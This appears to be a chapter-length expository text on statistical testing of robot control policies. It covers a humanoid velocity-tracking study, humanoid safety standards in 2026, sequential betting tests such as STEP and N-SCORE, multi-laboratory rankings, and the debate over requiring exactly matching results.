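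The accuracy guarantee is weaker than stated, because R = 0.7 is below the highest possible score of 1. Weng and colleagues say they chose parameters to keep the real tests practical. But the longest plain-sampling run implies a standard deviation of about 0.29, the same as for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some scores almost certainly exceeded 0.7. With R = 1, that run would have taken about 750 tests. Using R = 1 would matter more for the real tests, because they were shorter and the range term made up most of their error bound.

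### Two real runs and the gap to simulation

For the real tests, four motion-capture cameras tracked five markers on the G1's head and torso. Weng and colleagues ran importance sampling once, which took 240 tests over three days. They also did an adaptive run on the same robot in the same place, which took 222 tests in one day. The two runs were seven days apart, and both gave 0.39.

This agreement is encouraging, because the team recalibrated the cameras before each run and once during the adaptive run. But it comes from only one pair of runs, and a test whose runs agreed half the time would have a 50% chance of producing the same evidence. The pair also doesn't show what would happen in another laboratory, with a different floor, camera system or G1.

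Weng and colleagues conclude that the robot's tracking performance clearly differs between simulation and reality, but their guarantee does not establish this. With cells 0.076 wide, the simulated result of 0.47 and the real result of 0.39 are the midpoints of neighbouring cells, so two almost equal estimates on either side of the shared boundary at about 0.43 could round to these values. The error bands for the true values also overlap, running from 0.39 to 0.55 in simulation and from 0.31 to 0.47 in reality.

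The repeated runs provide better evidence. None of the 40 simulated runs fell below the boundary, which would be very unlikely if the true simulated score were less than about 0.015 above it. Both real runs fell below the boundary, with typical errors of about 0.005. The simulated and real scores therefore probably differ, by anywhere from about 0.01 to nearly 0.15.

The number of tests is separate evidence that the real robot and the simulation differed. The same adaptive method stopped after 222 tests on the real robot but needed at least 442 in simulation. The stopping rule implies that weighted scores had a standard deviation of about 0.07 on the real robot and at least 0.2 in simulation, so the real robot's score apparently depended much less on the command.

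A lower score means better tracking, so the G1 apparently did better in reality than in the simulator. This is unusual for a controller trained in simulation, although Weng and colleagues tested it in a different simulator (MuJoCo) from the one used in training (Isaac Gym). They also measured speed differently in the two settings. On the real robot, they calculated it from successive camera positions without smoothing, which would normally add noise and raise the score. Before attributing the difference to the simulator's physics, a tester should check that both programs calculate the score the same way.

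Unrounded averages would have been more useful here. With typical errors of 0.01 and 0.005, a difference of 0.08 would be about seven times its typical error, leaving little doubt that the difference was real. A team that wants both matching reports and a precise comparison should publish the unrounded average and its confidence interval next to the rounded result.

### Humanoid safety standards in late 2026

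In July 2026, after Weng and colleagues ran these experiments, ISO published the fifth part of *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026), which describes methods for specifying and evaluating the locomotion of legged robots. Buyers can use it for acceptance tests. According to 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, a report for China's state broadcaster, the standard covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, and assessment of how well robots perceive their surroundings and make decisions.

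The standard could give velocity tracking and similar tests a common procedure, but ISO states that the standard is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements.

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover safety. Most existing rules assume that a robot stays upright when its power goes off, but a humanoid has to keep balancing and may fall on someone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* therefore covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work officially began in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, aiming to publish around May 2028.

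Even then, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it will not cover household robots. A second part will later address how companies integrate the robots into their operations. A laboratory that measures how often an industrial humanoid falls currently has no finished ISO safety standard for balancing robots to compare the result with.

A Chinese government draft from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would cover privacy, accountability and emotional dependence on robots.

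Manufacturers are moving faster than standards committees. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to exceed 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages by April 2028. The ISO safety standard is due in May 2028.

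## Comparing robot policies with intervals and sequential tests

Most researchers who run repeated robot trials want to compare two policies, usually to find out whether a new one works better than an old one. A policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images and joint readings into movements. Laboratories need to limit the chance of naming the wrong policy as better and to report how uncertain the comparison is, but two laboratories do not have to report the same number.

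*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares two publicly available policies, Octo and OpenVLA, on a robot arm that had to put a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in Octo's favour to 20 in OpenVLA's, so the trials do not show which is better. A second laboratory could find Octo two points ahead without contradicting this result.

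### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator who fixes the number of trials in advance may waste most of them on an easy comparison or have too few for a hard one. If the evaluator instead adds trials until an ordinary test gives a significant result, each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false claim. The 2025 paper's method, STEP, lets the evaluator check the data after every trial. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and c, here the largest acceptable chance of declaring the new policy better when it is not.

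STEP fixes in advance which tallies of successes will end the test. It spreads c evenly over the trials, so with c = 5% and a maximum of 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the allowance. For each number of trials, it calculates how likely each tally would be if the two policies were equally good, whatever their shared success rate. It then selects as many tallies for stopping as the allowance permits.

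In a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP needed only 19 trials of each version to reach a decision when the maximum was 50, and 23 when it was 500. Setting a generous maximum therefore cost little. (The trials used five starting positions, ten times each, so strictly the decision applies only to those five.)

The carrot trials ended without a decision. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the true success rates were 68% and 76%, the evaluator would need to allow up to 500 trials of each policy to be confident of detecting the difference. Robotics papers typically report 10 to 60 trials, which is too few to distinguish policies this similar.

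### Betting on ten pairs of trials

STEP works only with results recorded as success or failure. N-SCORE, which Snyder and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task the robot completed. It uses the gambler from the earlier discussion of stopping rules, who now bets that the new policy will score higher than the old one.

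In each round, the evaluator runs both policies once. The gambler starts with one dollar, and each round multiplies the money by

1 + b(ψ_new − ψ_old)

where ψ_new and ψ_old are the two scores and b is the share of the money at stake, between 0 and 1. The gambler must choose b before seeing the scores. Here is a made-up run with b = 0.8:

| Round | New policy | Old policy | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
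| 1 | success | failure | 1.8 | $1.80 |
| 2 | success | failure | 1.8 | $3.24 |
| 3 | success | success | 1 | $3.24 |
| 4 | failure | success | 0.2 | $0.65 |
| 5 | success | failure | 1.8 | $1.17 |
| 6 | success | failure | 1.8 | $2.10 |
| 7 | success | failure | 1.8 | $3.78 |
| 8 | success | failure | 1.8 | $6.80 |
| 9 | success | failure | 1.8 | $12.24 |
| 10 | success | failure | 1.8 | $22.04 |

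The test stops when the money reaches 1/c dollars. With c = 0.05, the threshold is $20, so the evaluator stops after round 10 and declares the new policy better. If the money doesn't reach $20 within the planned rounds, the test ends without a decision.

If the new policy is no better than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If that chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible when no bet makes money on average. This bound is called Ville's inequality.

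The size of the bet affects only how quickly the test finishes. With b = 0.5, the same ten rounds would have left the gambler with $12.81, and the test would have continued. N-SCORE estimates the distribution of each policy's scores from the results so far and chooses the b that should make the money grow fastest. It bets nothing in the first round because it has no results yet.

Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The product of independent e-values is also an e-value. If one laboratory finished with $6 and another, also starting from $1, finished with $5, their combined e-value would be 30. That is enough for a decision at c = 0.05, although neither laboratory's result was enough alone.

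### What the guarantee covers

When the new policy is not better, the chance that the test declares it better is at most c. The proof in the 2026 paper supports this guarantee, but the theorem as printed reverses it, giving c as the maximum chance that the new policy is not better when the test declares it better. The paper states the guarantee correctly elsewhere.

The difference matters when reading a list of claimed improvements. Suppose a team tests 100 new policies, of which 10 are really better, and the test detects 8 of these. With c = 0.05, it may also wrongly approve 4.5 of the other 90 on average. More than a third of the claimed improvements would be false, even though the test worked as intended.

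Two laboratories running the test can also reach different results, with one finding a better policy and the other reaching no decision. If both laboratories test in both directions with c = 0.05, they name opposite winners less than 10% of the time for any pair of policies. For two equally good policies, the chance is at most 0.5%, because both laboratories would have to make a false claim.

These guarantees assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Alternating the policies between trials helps, because a slow change in the robot then affects both about equally. An evaluator who ran all the trials of one policy first could mistake the effect of a warming motor for a difference between policies.

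### Savings in robot trials

Snyder and colleagues applied their method to recorded trials from a study by Barreiros and colleagues. In each of ten tasks, that study compared a policy first trained on many tasks with one trained from scratch on a single task. It ran each policy 50 times per task on real robots and 200 in simulation. The table shows how many trials each method would have used, counting both policies. WSR is an older betting method.

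| | Five tasks on real robots | Five tasks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded trials | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, partial credit | 260 | 604 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE saved 43% of the trials on real robots and 70% in simulation. The paper also gives the first figure as 50%, which is closer to WSR's 48%. Most of the gain over STEP came from the more detailed scores. In an apple-cutting task, for example, 50 trials of each policy were not enough to tell the policies apart by success or failure, but 29 were enough with partial credit.

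The percentage of trials saved depends on the size of the original study, since stopping after 29 trials saves a larger share of 200 trials than of 50. The percentages also come from replaying one set of recordings in a single order, and a different order could have changed the stopping times. Over many repeated comparisons on artificial success-or-failure data, N-SCORE needed an average of about 118 trials of each policy, compared with 95 for STEP and 225 for WSR.

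Partial credit can also rank a policy that never finishes a task above one that sometimes does. A policy that always completes 60% of the task scores 0.6, while one that finishes half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5. N-SCORE would eventually rank the first policy higher, but a buyer who needs finished work would choose the second.

### Rankings from several laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies at seven universities, all using the same model of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings. In each session, a central server assigned two policies, and the evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which was which. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score and said which one was better.

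The project collected 612 of these comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and ranked all the policies by average progress. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this reference ranking more closely than did the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy.

That is good evidence that varied tasks matter, but because Atreya and colleagues pooled the results from all seven universities, it does not show whether each university would have ranked the policies in the same order. The check also favours the paired comparisons, because they come from the same tasks as the reference ranking and share two-sevenths of its trials. Even individual evaluators were sometimes inconsistent. In 11% of comparisons, the stated preference did not match the progress scores.

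Snyder and colleagues used N-SCORE to rank four of these policies. The ranking takes six pairwise comparisons, so they divided c = 0.05 by six, which raises the gambler's target from $20 to $120. N-SCORE separated all four policies with 1,419 of about 2,560 recorded trials, and needed only 18 trials of the weakest policy. WSR used 1,881 trials and could not separate two of the policies. *AnyRank* (2026), from some of the same researchers, also applies sequential testing to rankings.

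In *RB2* (2022), an earlier benchmark by Dasari and colleagues, two laboratories each ranked five learning methods on pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping. Their complete rankings differed on all four tasks, and only 14 of the 20 individual ranks matched.

Comparing the methods two at a time is more informative. Each task has ten pairs, for a total of 40. The laboratories agreed on 30 pairs, either putting the same method ahead or both reporting a tie. For the other ten, one laboratory ranked one method higher and the other reported a tie, so the laboratories never ranked a pair in opposite orders. Six of the ten mismatches came from the zipping task, where one laboratory separated the top four methods and the other ranked them equal.

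The laboratories had to train the policies separately, so some of the differences may come from training rather than testing. But a rule requiring identical rankings would have recorded four failures out of four, even though neither laboratory's results contradicted the other's.

### The dispute over exact equality

For the robot that fails once in 1,000 tests, reaching 90% exact agreement on a rounded number took about 1.7 million tests. A laboratory that ran that many tests and did not round its result could reduce its margin of error from 0.2 to about 0.06 failures per 1,000 tests.

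Rounding can also exaggerate a small disagreement. If two rounded results differ, they differ by at least a whole cell, however close the original estimates were. In the earlier example, two laboratories whose estimates were 0.09 percentage points apart could report rates 0.4 points apart, and a reader who saw only the rounded rates would think the robots were quite different.

Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two laboratories' results agree. Critics of exact equality can point out that two 95% intervals from the same number of tests on the same robot overlap more than 99% of the time, without rounding or shared random numbers. But if each laboratory ran only ten tests, the intervals would be so wide that they would overlap for almost any two robots. It is better to compare the difference between the results with its standard error, and to require enough tests to keep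 that standard error small.

Supporters of exact equality point out that a rule or a published rating eventually needs one number. A buyer comparing star ratings does not want to interpret two intervals, and a regulator has to pass or fail the robot. A shared number is also easy to audit, since anyone can repeat the test and check whether the result matches.

A pass limit does not strictly need a repeatable measurement, though. A regulator could pass a robot only if the test shows, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the limit. With a limit of 1% and 1,000 tests, the robot could fail at most four times. A robot with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass about 3% of the time, and two laboratories testing it would reach the same result about 94% of the time, compared with 51% if ten failures were allowed.

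This rule moves the disagreement to safer robots. A robot that fails about 0.47% of the time would pass only half its tests, so makers would have to build robots that fail even less often or pay for longer tests. For a safety rule, it is probably better for laboratories to disagree about robots that fail half as often as allowed than about robots at the limit, but only a shared random limit keeps disagreement low for every robot.

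If a test allows 10% disagreement between two laboratories, a mismatch may be due to chance, and an auditor cannot tell from the rounded numbers alone whether the estimates were close. The auditor could instead use a betting test, treating the laboratories as the two policies and betting that one would record more failures. Reaching the test's target would be evidence of a real difference in the robots or the procedures, but missing it would not prove that the laboratories agree, which is a weakness if the aim is to certify a result.

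A matching number is therefore most useful for a published rating with a few broad categories, where rounding does little harm. Requiring one to decide which of two policies is better adds work without making the decision more reliable.

### Why a few dozen trials say little about rare failures

The savings in robot trials come from comparisons where success and failure are both common or the policies differ greatly. In the hardest simulated task in the 2025 paper, stacking cubes, one policy never succeeded in 500 trials and the other succeeded in 3% of them. STEP needed 225 trials of each to tell the two policies apart with c = 0.01. Distinguishing a robot that never fails from one that fails in 3% of trials is the same problem with success and failure swapped.

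Smaller failure rates take far more trials to compare. Suppose an old robot fails in 2 of every 1,000 trials and a new one fails in 1. Both succeed in more than 99% of rounds, and the gambler's money does not change in those rounds. Even with the best possible bet, reaching $20 takes about 53 rounds in which exactly one robot fails, which requires about 18,000 trials of each robot.

A new policy can be much better than a dangerous old one and still be unsafe. Even 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

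Importance sampling could reduce the number of encounters needed to compare two policies, because N-SCORE accepts any bounded score, including a weighted crash. For example, suppose two cars crash only when another vehicle cuts in front of them, one car once in 100,000 ordinary encounters and the other twice. Comparing them in normal traffic would take about 1.8 million encounters per car. If the tester makes cut-ins 100 times as common, each crash gets a weight of 1/100, and the comparison takes only about 18,000.

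This works only if the tester knows the largest possible weight, which is needed to scale the scores to between 0 and 1. If a crash on road debris could have a weight of 100, a cut-in crash would score only 1/10,000 and barely change the gambler's money. The comparison would then take at least 30 million encounters, far more than testing in normal traffic would.
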